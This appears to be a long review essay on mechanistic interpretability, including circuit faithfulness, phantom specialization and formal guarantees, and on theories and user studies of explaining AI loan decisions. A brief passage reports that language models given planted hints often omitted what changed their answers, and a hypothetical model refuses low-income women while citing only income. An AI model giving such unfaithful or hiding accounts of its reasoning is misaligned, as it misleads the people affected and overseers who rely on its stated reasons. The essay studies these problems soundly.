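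For GPT-2 Small, the program sorted a mixture of recipient sentences and repeated sequences into seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. The circuits for the sequence groups scored highly on sequences and near zero on almost all recipient sentences. When the researchers divided the prompts at random instead, every group's circuit worked about equally well on both tasks.

Within a single task, the results were less clear. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, the groups mostly followed the variants: between 87% and 100% of the examples were in a group that one variant dominated. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of these pairs, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random division produced a boundary in two pairs. For the other pairs, grouping was not consistently better than random division.

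The researchers also told the program how many variants each of these mixtures contained. When it chose the number itself, it split the prompts too finely. It relies on scores from single prompts, which are noisy. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about where the model's mechanisms differ, which seems right.

Even if the grouping is correct, someone still has to work out what the prompts in each group have in common. There is also no established way to decide which group a new prompt belongs to, so a user who wants to understand a new answer may not know which circuit explains it.

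### Different circuits for the same computation

A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and see two mechanisms where there is only one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task with a fixed prompt layout. The model sees five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again, and has to continue with the sixth. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency levels and a mixed sample. They searched for a circuit three times under each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

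Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and the difference was statistically reliable. To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers started with the connections shared by all five conditions and added those found in only one condition. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition they came from and by almost as much, 73.3 points, on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original one.

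Swapping the models' internal states led to the same conclusion. When the researchers replaced the state from a prompt at one frequency level with the state from a prompt at another, the four larger models gave the answer that matched the new state at least 94% of the time.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization" and attribute it to redundancy. If a model has two routes to the same result, a program that prunes connections needs to keep only one, and which one it keeps can depend on small differences between the prompts. Even repeated searches at the same frequency level found different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits, but each circuit was about as accurate on the other searches' test prompts as on its own.

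To check that their tests could detect two mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on a task that has two. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a table memorised in training. In six of these models, switching off components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

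According to this work, a difference between two lists of connections isn't enough to show that there are two mechanisms, and researchers also have to test each circuit on the other's prompts. The work doesn't show that a model always uses one mechanism per task. Rai and colleagues tested their circuits this way, so their seven clearest cases remain valid. They also changed the layout and wording of prompts, which Bayat Makou and colleagues kept fixed.

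The overlap figures in both papers support the warning about comparing lists. In the experiments by Rai and colleagues, the median overlap (shared connections divided by all the connections in either circuit) was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that transferred neither way. Circuits for different word frequencies in the largest Pythia model overlapped by only 0.37 on average, despite doing the same job. The search methods and circuit sizes differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't indicate a general threshold below which two circuits must be different mechanisms.

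One-way transfer is also weak evidence that a model uses two mechanisms. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the rarer words got 92.1% of the prompts with more common words right, while circuits from the more common words got only 71.7% of the prompts with rarer words right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. Circuit size can't explain the 86 one-way pairs that Rai and colleagues found, because their circuits were all the same size. But they too treat only failure in both directions as strong evidence of two mechanisms. Whatever the cause, a circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour on some kind of prompt shouldn't be used to explain it there, even if a better circuit would reveal the same mechanism.

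### When the score prefers the worse circuit

All these comparisons rely on faithfulness scores. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such scores rank circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit on 100 prompts by how close its output probabilities were to the model's. On another 100 prompts, they measured how well it reproduced the model's behaviour, usually by counting how often it gave the same answer as the model, even when that answer was wrong. The score misranks two circuits if the one with the better score reproduces the behaviour less well.

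Among circuits that four standard search methods found in language models, the score misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs. That is better than chance, which would misrank about half, but a researcher who used the score to choose between two circuits would still regularly choose the worse one.

Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to how researchers test circuits. The connections outside the circuit carry replacement values, so the components inside receive combinations of inputs that might never occur in the intact model. A circuit can score well because it works well on these unusual inputs. When Geng's team restored some of the intact model's signals, 96 of 100 persistent misrankings reversed. They had selected those cases, so the figure doesn't show what share of all misrankings has this cause.

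The choice of replacement values can greatly affect how reliably the score ranks circuits. In one task, the model has to complete a phrase with a year later than the one given. The researchers made pairs of equal-sized circuits for this task by swapping components in and out of a published circuit. The score misranked 4.4% of the pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, and 53.4% when they were all zero. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-ranked circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse at the task. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the replacement values reversed the ranking of whole search methods. The toolkit therefore reports several checks instead of one score.

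Some of the disagreement arises because the two measures capture different things. Suppose the model gives one answer a probability of 55% and the alternative 45%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% is very close to the model but picks the other answer, while a circuit that gives them 90% and 10% picks the same answer with far too much confidence. The first circuit is better for explaining the model's uncertainty, and the second for explaining its answer. The test of behaviour also uses replacement values from other prompts, so it doesn't show the mechanism directly either. When the faithfulness score used the same kind of replacement, the average loss in the misranked pairs of edited circuits was only 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points on the four language-model tasks.

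The level of detail at which a circuit is tested also matters. Some tests keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the apparent accuracy of the shared core in the largest Pythia model by 85 percentage points. Anyone who took the circuit's listed connections as the explanation would then credit them with accuracy that came from unlisted ones.

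Comparisons between models are just as sensitive. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one trained to have 75% of its weights at zero. The models' lists of ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped heavily. But many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the program broke ties at random instead of by a fixed rule. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low, sometimes close to the level expected by chance.

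Ties can create an overlap. If the same 50 heads tie for first place in both models, a program that always takes the first ten in numerical order will return identical lists. If it instead picks ten at random for each model, the lists will share two heads on average.

Some claims that Sheng and Fu tested had more direct support. In the sparse model, some components belonged to the circuit for proofs that combine two rules but not to the circuit for either rule alone. Switching off these components lowered accuracy on the combined proofs but left accuracy on the single-rule proofs largely intact.

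### Guarantees over a range of inputs

A score on test prompts can't rule out a failure between them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use verifiers, programs that prove statements about every input in a continuous region. Their first guarantee covers the input. Let G be the network, C the circuit, and t the largest difference in output that the researcher will tolerate. The circuit is input-robust around an example x if

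$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert\le t\quad\text{for every } z \text{ within distance } r \text{ of } x,$$

where the parts outside the circuit have fixed values.

Suppose a network computes 2x + max(0, x − 1), and a proposed circuit keeps only the 2x term and sets the other to zero. The circuit matches the network exactly at the test points 0, 0.5 and 1, but at x = 1.2 their outputs differ by 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.1, the circuit passes at all three points but fails on the full range from 0 to 1.2. It would pass on the range from 0 to 1.1.

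To check this in a real network, Hadad and colleagues join the network to a copy of the circuit and feed both the same input. The verifier then tries to prove that no permitted input makes their outputs differ by more than t. If it succeeds, the proof covers infinitely many inputs, including ones nobody tested.

The second guarantee covers the replacement values. It lets the parts outside the circuit take any combination of values they would have for some input in the region, instead of fixing them at zero or an average. The full network runs on a second input from the region to produce these values, while the circuit runs on the original example. The verifier has to show that no second input moves the circuit's output more than t away from the network's output on the original example. In the invented network, the removed part can take any value from 0 to 0.2 when the region runs from 0 to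 1.2, so the circuit fails this test too. With this guarantee, the researcher doesn't have to pick one arbitrary replacement value, but still has to choose the region.

The third guarantee is that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary, and it comes in four strengths. Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with a network that takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. The network has six components and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Component 1 copies b, components 2 and 3 copy a, components 4 and 5 are 1 if a and b differ, and component 6 is always 0. Components 2 and 3 cancel out, as do 4 and 5, and component 6 adds nothing, so the network outputs b.

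| Guarantee | Meaning | Example circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | 1 |

The deletion algorithm for sufficient reasons needs only one pass, because fixing more facts never breaks the guarantee. But a circuit can work with component 1 alone, fail when component 2 is added, and work again when component 3 is added too. For circuits in general, even repeated passes through all the components guarantee only local minimality.

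The example also shows that these guarantees don't identify a unique mechanism. Components 2 and 4 together always give the right output, and so does component 1, so a verifier can certify both circuits even though they obtain b in different ways.

Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on vision models that verification researchers commonly use. Their circuits had proven guarantees, while circuits found by sampling stopped agreeing with the network after extremely small changes to the input. As with sufficient reasons, faster programs alone wouldn't extend this to language models. Moving a question from the first box to the eighth isn't a small numerical change like slightly lightening a pixel. A guarantee for inputs numerically close to "10 + 50 =" wouldn't cover the same sum written in words.

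### Stating the range

The title of a task explanation should therefore match the prompts it was built on. The writer should describe the form of those prompts, what varied and what stayed fixed, and report how often the full model gets them right. The writer should also give the circuit's score on each variant next to the score of a circuit found on that variant, because 0.6 is close to the best available score if that is 0.65, but well short of it if that is 0.95. Any scores above 1 should be listed individually, since an average can hide them.

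Readers also need to know how the researchers obtained the scores, including the size of the circuit, the replacement values, the corrupted prompts, whether the test kept single connections or whole components, and how much the circuit changed when they repeated the search. If the explanation has a formal guarantee, the writer should give the guarantee's region and tolerance.

The first-box circuit contains 5% of the connections in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It scores 0.80 when a prompt lists eight objects in lettered boxes and asks about the first, 0.68 to 0.89 when it asks about the second to seventh, and 0.27 when it asks about the eighth. An accurate description of the circuit would include the model, the type of prompt and these scores, so "how Qwen finds an object in a list" would be too broad.

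## Does the explanation answer the question the person asked?

An engineer could use such an exact description, but someone a lender has just turned down usually wants far less detail, and what they need to hear depends on what they already know.

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) define an explanation relative to what the person asking already knows. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which Mr Johansson has lung cancer after working for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer, but not where he worked, needs to hear about his job, while someone who already knows about the job needs to hear what asbestos does to the lungs.

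### What the person already knows

Halpern and Pearl describe the world with a causal model, a set of variables with equations that show how some of them depend on others. The lender's rule is an equation of this kind, with the decision on one side and the four facts about the applicant on the other. They represent a person's knowledge as a set K, which contains every situation that the person still considers possible. Relative to K, a fact or combination of facts explains an outcome if it meets four conditions:

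1. The outcome occurs in every situation in K, so the person accepts that it happened.
2. In every situation in K where the fact is true, it is a cause of the outcome.
3. No smaller part of it meets the second condition.
4. The person doesn't yet know whether the fact is true.

A fact is clearly a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern and Pearl also count as causes some facts that would have made the difference if another cause had been absent. B's low income is a cause of the refusal in this sense, because it would have made the difference if B had had a clean record.

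Naming a cause of an event doesn't always explain it. Suppose two arsonists drop matches in a forest, and an investigator doesn't yet know whether they or a bolt of lightning started the fire. If one match is enough to burn the forest down, naming one arsonist explains the fire. If it takes both matches, each arsonist is still a cause, but naming one doesn't explain the fire, because the investigator still has to find out about the other match.

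### How good is a partial explanation?

The second condition is strict, and many everyday explanations fail it. In another of Gärdenfors's examples, an observer sees that Victoria has a tan and asks why. "She went to the Canary Islands" would satisfy most people. But the observer can't rule out that the islands were cloudy and Victoria got her tan at a salon, in which case the trip didn't cause it. The complete explanation is that she went to the islands and it was sunny there.

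Halpern and Pearl call the shorter answer a partial explanation. They define its goodness as

$$\Pr\left(\mathcal{K}_{X=x,\varphi}\mid X=x\right),$$

where X=x is the explanation, φ is the outcome, and the set on the left is K without the situations in which X=x is true but didn't cause φ. In other words, goodness is the probability that the explanation, if true, really is a cause. If the observer thinks there is a 90% chance that the islands were sunny, given the holiday and the tan, the partial explanation has a goodness of 0.9. A complete explanation has a goodness of 1.

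This probability is higher than the chance of sun on the islands, because the tan is evidence of sun. Suppose the islands are sunny three-quarters of the time, and Victoria visits a salon a third of the time whatever the weather. Out of 12 holidays, nine would be sunny and give her a tan. She would get a tan at the salon on one of the three cloudy ones. The holiday would therefore be a cause of nine tans out of ten, and its goodness would be 0.9.

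A good partial explanation can still be uninformative. Oxygen is a cause of almost every forest fire, but learning that the air contains oxygen hardly changes anyone's estimate of the chance of a fire. Halpern and Pearl therefore also measure explanatory power, which uses the probabilities from before the observer saw the outcome. Gärdenfors's measure is the probability of the outcome given the explanation, which for Victoria's holiday is 10/12, or about 0.83. Halpern and Pearl count only the nine cases in which the holiday was a cause, which gives 9/12, or 0.75. Their measure gives a falling barometer no power to explain rain, although rain often follows, because pushing the needle back up wouldn't stop the rain. They don't say how to weigh explanatory power, goodness and the probability that the explanation is true against one another.

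We can apply the measure of goodness to the lender. Suppose a broker knows the lender's rule, and knows that the lender refused a certain applicant, but hasn't seen the file. The broker considers all 11 kinds of refused applicant equally likely. Seven of them have low incomes, and for six of those the low income is a cause of the refusal. The seventh has a stable job and a guarantor, which make up for the income, and lost the loan only because of a past default. For the broker, "low income" is a partial explanation with a goodness of 6/7. (The 7/8 in the first section answers a different question, namely how often a low income leads to refusal.)

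Applicant A is in the opposite position and knows everything in the file but nothing about the rule. Halpern and Pearl allow for this by letting an explanation include information about the causal model, such as "a guarantor can make up for a low income". But they still require the facts it cites to be new to the person. A already knows all four facts, so taken literally, the definition rules out any explanation of the refusal that cites A's low income. A revised definition, restated in Halpern's *Mathematical Explanations* (2024), makes novelty optional and calls an explanation "nontrivial" if the facts it cites are new. This is an improvement, but an explanation citing A's low income would still not count as nontrivial, even though A would learn from it that income counted.

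### What the person wants to do

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, keep the first of the four conditions and drop the other three. On their account, an explanation tells a listener that something was a cause, and it is good to the extent that it helps the listener make better choices. They measure this by

$$\text{Goodness}(m)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid m)\,R(a)-\sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a).$$

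Here m is the explanation, R(a) is the actual reward from action a, and π is the probability that the listener chooses a, with the explanation in the first sum and without it in the second. A negative result means that giving no explanation would have been better.

In one example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and the fire needed both the thatch and the drought. Bob knows that both were present, but not whether either causes fires. He is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof. The answers "because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" are both true, and each rules out one of the four causal structures that Bob considers equally likely. The two answers are equally informative, but the first is more useful for his decision.

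The example only works if the listener sometimes chooses badly. With the rewards that Harding and colleagues assign, a perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof before hearing anything, so neither answer could help him. Their model has a parameter for how reliably the listener picks the better option. If we set this parameter to 1 and assume Bob takes each answer literally, he has a 62% chance of replacing the roof without an explanation, 73% after hearing about the thatch and 58% after hearing about the drought. The drought explanation is true, but it leaves Bob worse off than no explanation.

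The same approach distinguishes between two true explanations of why A was refused a loan. Suppose A can't earn more but has an uncle who would act as guarantor. A can use the explanation "because you had no guarantor" to get a loan, but not "because your income was low".

The lender may not know about the uncle, though. When the speaker doesn't know the listener's plans, Harding and colleagues substitute a "manipulation game", in which the listener picks one variable to change and scores according to how often changing it would reverse the outcome across all possible cases. Under the lender's rule, changing the income reverses the decision for six of the 16 kinds of applicant, and changing the guarantor does so for only two. A lender that relied on this game would tell A about the income, even though knowing about the guarantor would be more useful to A.

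Their account also covers what a listener learns from an omission. In another example, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday and wonders whether that is another. He asks their friend Alice, who replies, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that, but he can reasonably conclude that the birthday is not a cause, because Alice would have mentioned it. A known cause can therefore be a good explanation, contrary to the fourth condition above.

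Bob's inference depends on Alice wanting to help him, and Harding and colleagues assume a perfectly cooperative speaker in all their examples. If A reasoned like Bob after hearing "because your income was low", A would conclude that a guarantor wouldn't have helped, and so wouldn't ask the uncle.

### Fair and adequate explanations

Asher and colleagues allow for an explainer who may not want to help. In their loan example, a bank tells a woman who earns €50,000 that she would have got the loan if she had earned €100,000. This explanation is partial in three ways.

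The bank's statement doesn't mention the conditions that have to stay the same. Asher and colleagues point out that the applicant might get the loan with €100,000, be refused it with €100,000 and a fraud conviction, and get it after all if a court then overturned the conviction and she received a medal. All three statements can be true because each describes what would happen under the smallest change to her actual circumstances that fits its "if" clause. The bank's statement also doesn't give all the conditions that lead to approval, so other applicants may learn little from it about their own cases. It also leaves out other changes that would have reversed her refusal, such as being a man with the same income.

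A's case has the same structure:

| Change to A's file | Clean record | High income | Stable job | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Higher income | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Approve |
| Guarantor | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Approve |

The lender can tell A about the second row without mentioning the third, and everything it says will be true. If we replace "guarantor" with "male" in the table, the lender requires a high income only from women, and it can hide this by talking about income.

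Repairing the first kind of partiality doesn't help with this. Asher and colleagues show how to extend a counterfactual into a set of facts that logically guarantees the better outcome. For the second row of the table, that set is a clean record and a high income. The extended statement is logically complete but still leaves out the guarantor.

They propose starting from the belief that made the refusal surprising. Sometimes the belief is incomplete because the person thinks that only certain facts count. A, for example, might believe that the lender looks only at records and jobs. The explanation must then include a change to some other fact that would have reversed the decision. In other cases the belief is mistaken. The woman knew that income mattered but thought €50,000 was enough, so she needs to know an income that would have been enough.

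A third condition is that, for every prejudicial factor that affects the person, the explanation must include a case in which the applicant has the favoured characteristic and gets the loan. The factor doesn't have to appear in the bank's data under its own name, because the definition also covers combinations of other features that amount to it. A set of counterfactuals is "fair and adequate" if together they meet all three conditions. The bank would have to tell the woman both that €100,000 would have been enough and that €50,000 would have been enough for a man.

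The counterfactuals must also stay within a chosen distance of the person's actual case, because an applicant with too many changes is no longer a version of the same person. The right distance depends on who receives the explanation. No single change would reverse B's refusal, so with a limit of one change, the lender could not give B a counterfactual. With a limit of two, it could tell B that a clean record and a high income together would have been enough.

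### Gaps in the definition

Taken alone, the formula for the condition on prejudice would allow the bank to answer "a man with €100,000 would have got the loan", which is true but doesn't reveal that being a man was enough. The bank must therefore give only changes that contain nothing unnecessary. Asher and colleagues define such changes elsewhere in the paper, and they clearly intend the bank to reveal every factor that would have reversed the decision.

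Their definition also fails to capture prejudice when something else would have led to the same refusal. Suppose the woman has a past default and the bank refuses everyone with a default. The bank would then have refused her even if she were a man, so under the formal definition there is no biased dependency in her case. But once the default is off her record, the bank will still demand twice as much income from her as from a man.

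The formula doesn't cover omissions that are harmful but not prejudicial. If A's only false belief was that the lender ignores income, "with a high income you would have got the loan" corrects it, and the lender doesn't have to mention the guarantor. One could instead require the lender to report all the minimal changes. A and B have only two each, but if a model had 100 yes-or-no features and changing any two of them would reverse a decision, there would be 4,950 to report.

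Asher and colleagues also start from a questionable claim, that a person whose beliefs already predict the outcome has no need to ask why it happened. A woman who expects the bank to discriminate against her won't be surprised by a refusal, but she has as much use for an explanation as anyone. They would reply that she is asking a different question, whether the bank's reasons were the ones she suspected, but the bank should answer that question too.

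The woman may also want to know whether people with her income really fail to repay their loans. She can't learn this from a counterfactual about the model. Programs can find counterfactuals with the same methods that produce adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that change a model's output. Asher and colleagues warn that such changes may have little connection with the cases the model was trained on. They can be valid explanations of the model even when they poorly explain the outcome it is meant to predict.

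### Getting an answer from an unwilling explainer

Asher and colleagues treat the exchange between the bank and the applicant as a game to find out how hard it is to get a fair and adequate explanation. Only the bank has access to the model. It must answer truthfully but may prefer answers that don't help the applicant. She wins when she has all the counterfactuals she needs, and how long this takes depends on what she is allowed to ask.

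If the person can only ask for another counterfactual, the bank can give her every irrelevant one first. In the worst case, the number of counterfactuals grows exponentially with the number of facts. With 20 yes-or-no facts, there are over a million combinations of changes, or 1,350 if at most three facts can change.

She does better if she can direct the search herself by asking about a particular change, such as "What if I were a man?" The problem is still PLS-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that can be solved by repeatedly moving to a slightly better candidate. Each step is easy, but there may be very many steps, and nobody knows an efficient method that works for all such problems.

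The quickest approach is for the applicant to challenge the bank. She claims that certain facts about her should have been enough for a loan, and the bank must correct or complete the claim. The number of moves then grows only in proportion to the number of counterfactuals she needs. In Asher and colleagues' example, which by this point concerns race instead of sex, she claims that her salary should have been enough, and the bank replies that it would have been if she were white. A could similarly claim, "A clean record and a stable job should be enough, even with a low income." The lender would then have to mention the guarantor to complete the claim.

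These results support giving applicants a right to reply, because a challenge shows the explainer which belief needs correcting. But the results depend on truthful answers, and an applicant who can't run the model can't check them.

### Does the person have to be satisfied?

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, also make explanation relative to the person who asks. They compare telling a refused applicant that the algorithm's output was "no" with telling a child "because I said so". Each gives a reason, but neither gives any insight into the decision. They propose four conditions for an AI system's output to count as an effective explanation:

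- **Communicative effectiveness:** the user understands the explanation and what follows from it, and can deal with the system better as a result.
- **Enough accuracy:** the explanation is accurate enough for the context, even if a simpler account loses some detail.
- **Enough truth:** it is truthful enough, although not necessarily the whole truth. A doctor, for example, may spare a patient worrying details that make no difference.
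- **Epistemic satisfaction:** the user feels that the search for an explanation is over.

Besold and Uckelman consider each condition necessary and the four together sufficient. They leave open how much truth is enough.

There is a case for including satisfaction. If A understands the lender's answer and can act on it but still feels that something is missing, A may well be right, because A knows better than the lender what A was puzzled about. Besold and Uckelman go further and argue that nobody can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else.

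But if an explanation must satisfy its recipient to succeed, it can fail because of the recipient's attitudes or past experience. Someone who is sure that the bank is lying may reject an explanation that is true, clear and useful. Besold and Uckelman report a similar objection to requiring that explanations inspire trust, which is that trust depends on the user's attitudes and past experience.

Satisfaction also offers little protection against a misleading answer. The woman with €50,000 can understand the bank's statement about €100,000, plan around it and be satisfied with it. The statement is accurate, so it seems to meet all four conditions, yet it hides that the bank treats men differently. Requiring satisfaction could even reward a bank for finding the explanation that best discourages further questions. Satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an explanation was adequate, though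 dissatisfaction is still a good reason to let someone ask again.

### Reasons of the kind people give

When a loan officer refuses an application, people ask for the officer's reasons, check whether they are true and consider whether they justify the decision. They don't ask for a record of the officer's brain activity. One could argue that an AI system should meet the same standard. If A's low income and missing guarantor justify a refusal under the lender's policy, a trace of the model's computation would add nothing to the judgement that the refusal was justified.

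This argument works well when the policy determines the decision. The lender's rule requires it to refuse A, so the refusal is correct even if a language model made it because of the loan officer's note on the file. The argument works less well when the policy leaves room for judgement. Suppose the policy allows the lender to refuse people with low incomes but doesn't require it, and the model refuses women with low incomes while approving men with the same incomes. Every refusal letter could truthfully cite low income, which the policy allows as a reason, and no single letter would reveal the pattern.

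The main objection is that the stated reasons may not be what led the model to its decision. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any decision, and in the experiments with planted hints, models often left out something that had changed their answer. People also make up reasons for what they have done, but as Besold and Uckelman note, they generally don't accept such rationalisations from one another as adequate explanations either.

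A lender can rerun a model with one fact changed, which it can't do with a loan officer. If the refusal letter gives the lack of a guarantor as the reason, the lender can add one to the file and see whether the model approves the loan. If it doesn't, the letter was at best incomplete. But a reason can pass this test while another stays hidden. The bank's statement about income would pass, because the woman would have got the loan with an income of €100,000. To find the other reason, someone would have to think of rerunning her application with her sex changed to male.

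## What do people wrongly infer from a partial explanation?

Suppose the lender truthfully tells A that a guarantor would have been enough to get the loan. A may conclude that the missing guarantor was the main reason for the refusal, although the low income had the higher Shapley value. A may also advise B to find a guarantor, which would not help B. Neither inference follows, because the lender described only the effect of one change to A's file.

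### Nine people and one refused application

Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people to find out what they do when an explanation doesn't contain the answer they want. All had applied for a credit card, and none had formal training in machine learning. The interviews were about a sample applicant, Alex, who had asked for a higher credit limit. A small lending network had scored him 31 out of 100, and he needed 50 for approval.

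Participants saw three local explanations of Alex's score, one at a time: first a SHAP chart of feature importance, then a counterfactual explanation, and then a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Each curve shows how Alex's score would change if one fact varied and the others stayed the same.

After each explanation, the researchers asked which three facts had affected the score most, whether a particular fact had counted for or against Alex, whether increasing that fact's value would raise the score, and what Alex could change to reach 50. None of the three explanations gives enough information to answer all four questions.

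Participants generally understood what the explanations showed. When an explanation didn't contain the answer, they rarely said so and instead worked one out from their own assumptions about how the explanation worked.

| Explanation | What participants wrongly inferred from it | Participants (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Whether raising a fact would raise the score | 4 |
| Feature importance | What Alex should change | 3 |
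| Counterfactual | Which facts mattered most | 7 |
| Counterfactual | Whether a fact had counted for or against Alex | 4 |
| ICE curves | Which facts mattered most | 9 |
| ICE curves | Whether a fact had counted for or against Alex | 6 |
| ICE curves | How other applicants' scores would change | 9 |

These inferences are wrong but understandable. One participant thought that the fact with the steepest curve must have affected Alex's score the most. But a curve's steepness shows how much the score would change if the fact changed. Even if the curve for paying on time is steep, Alex's record may have barely affected his score if it is about average. Another participant reasoned that the facts with negative contributions must be too low, so Alex should raise them. But if a model gives the most points to people who have had three loans, someone with one loan and someone with six could both have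 a negative contribution, and only the first would gain from taking out another.

The lender's rule shows why the last inference in the table is wrong. A's curve for the guarantor jumps from refusal to approval, but B's is flat, which someone who had seen only A's curve could not know.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because they hide details of how they work that the reader needs to interpret them correctly. An explanation may leak for one question but not another. Readers can see that an ICE curve slopes upwards without knowing how it is made, but they need to know how it is made to understand why the slope can't be used to rank the facts.

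### Why more explanations didn't help

The researchers next showed participants all three explanations on one dashboard. Together, the explanations contained the answers to all four questions. Participants tended to choose a favourite explanation and use it for everything. One had used the ICE curves to rank the facts, saw that the feature importance chart seemed to match, and took this as proof that the curves could rank facts. Another couldn't make sense of the feature importance chart and ignored it.

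Participants then used a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. The chatbot made the right information easier to find, but often didn't change their view of the explanation they had started with. One participant read about feature importance and still wanted to use the ICE curves to rank the facts, because the curves also showed the effects of changes.

Nine interviews can show how a mistake arises but not how common it is. Every participant had also answered the questions from single explanations before seeing the dashboard, so they already had answers to defend. People who start with several explanations might do better. *Best of both worlds* (2021) offers some support for this. It tested 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners on images, and those who saw local explanations alongside global ones performed significantly better, with a score of 0.82. But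 they were specialists, and people can understand a model better without recognising what an explanation leaves out.

### Telling readers what an explanation cannot show

Research on misconceptions suggests that people are more likely to give up a false belief if they hear why it is wrong and what to believe instead. Xuan and colleagues applied this finding to a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. It works out what the user wants to know and checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and supplies an explanation that can. A language model interprets the question and words the reply, but ordinary programs calculate the explanations. The chatbot takes the explanations' limits from a list the researchers prepared.

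To test it, they recruited people online and kept 316 valid responses. They randomly assigned each participant one type of explanation, either feature importance or ICE curves, and one of three kinds of help. The first group received the explanation and a short note on what it communicates. The second also had a chatbot that pointed out when the explanation couldn't answer a question, but didn't offer a different explanation. The third had the full Navigator. Each of the six combinations had 51 to 54 participants.

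Participants studied two sample applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanation contained the answers to four. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Questions | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and second explanation |
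|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature importance, unanswerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, unanswerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Participants did very badly on the unanswerable questions when they had only the explanation and the note. Guessing at random would have scored about 28% on the questions about feature importance. Yet the instructions had told participants to judge whether the chart gave enough information, and "cannot tell" was always one of the choices. A refusal letter includes neither prompt, so its readers may be even less likely to notice what is missing.

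Participants who used the Navigator seem to have learned where the limits were, rather than just becoming suspicious of every explanation. General suspicion would have made them do worse on the answerable questions, but they did better. For ICE curves, their accuracy on those questions was 13.4 percentage points higher than that of the group with only the explanation.

The chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10, so some of the improvement may come from extra practice. Time can't explain much of the difference between the two chatbot groups, because they took almost equally long. No group in the online study received a second explanation without a statement of limits. The evidence that a second explanation alone wouldn't be enough comes from the nine interviews.

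The test also covered the same kinds of mistake the researchers had found in the interviews and added to the Navigator's list. It doesn't show whether people would recognise a limit nobody had anticipated, or remember the lesson a month later. Even straight after using the Navigator, participants got about a third of the unanswerable questions on feature importance wrong, and about two-fifths of those on ICE curves.

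People often seem to need such help. A language model classed 77.5% of the questions that participants typed into the two chatbots as beyond the scope of the explanation on the screen. When the explanation showed feature importance, these questions were most often about what the applicant could change.

Participants who were told only what the feature importance chart couldn't show rated it as less detailed than did participants who were told nothing about its limits. This effect disappeared among participants who also received a second explanation.

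### Earlier experiments on overgeneralising

Some years earlier, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues had seen people draw conclusions about a whole system from individual cases. In their 2021 study, *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, they showed people a table of 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Shading showed each fact's SHAP value, which is how much it raised or lowered the estimate. Participants could view more requests and try invented ones. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points, and took a test of how well they could predict its output.

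The 40 people supervised by a moderator got 2.85 of eight questions right on average, and the 107 who took part online got 2.66. Guessing would give 1.86. The online group's rating of their own understanding rose from 4.33 before they saw the explanations to 4.75 when they first saw them, then fell to 3.64 when they saw their test results.

Six participants described their thinking aloud. From a few striking cases, they often built a general rule, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk", and overlooked another fact that mattered. Some assumed that if a fact raised the risk at one value, a higher value would raise it further. The experiment shows that people felt they understood the model much better than they did. It doesn't show that the explanations made anyone worse at predicting the model, because nobody took the test without them.

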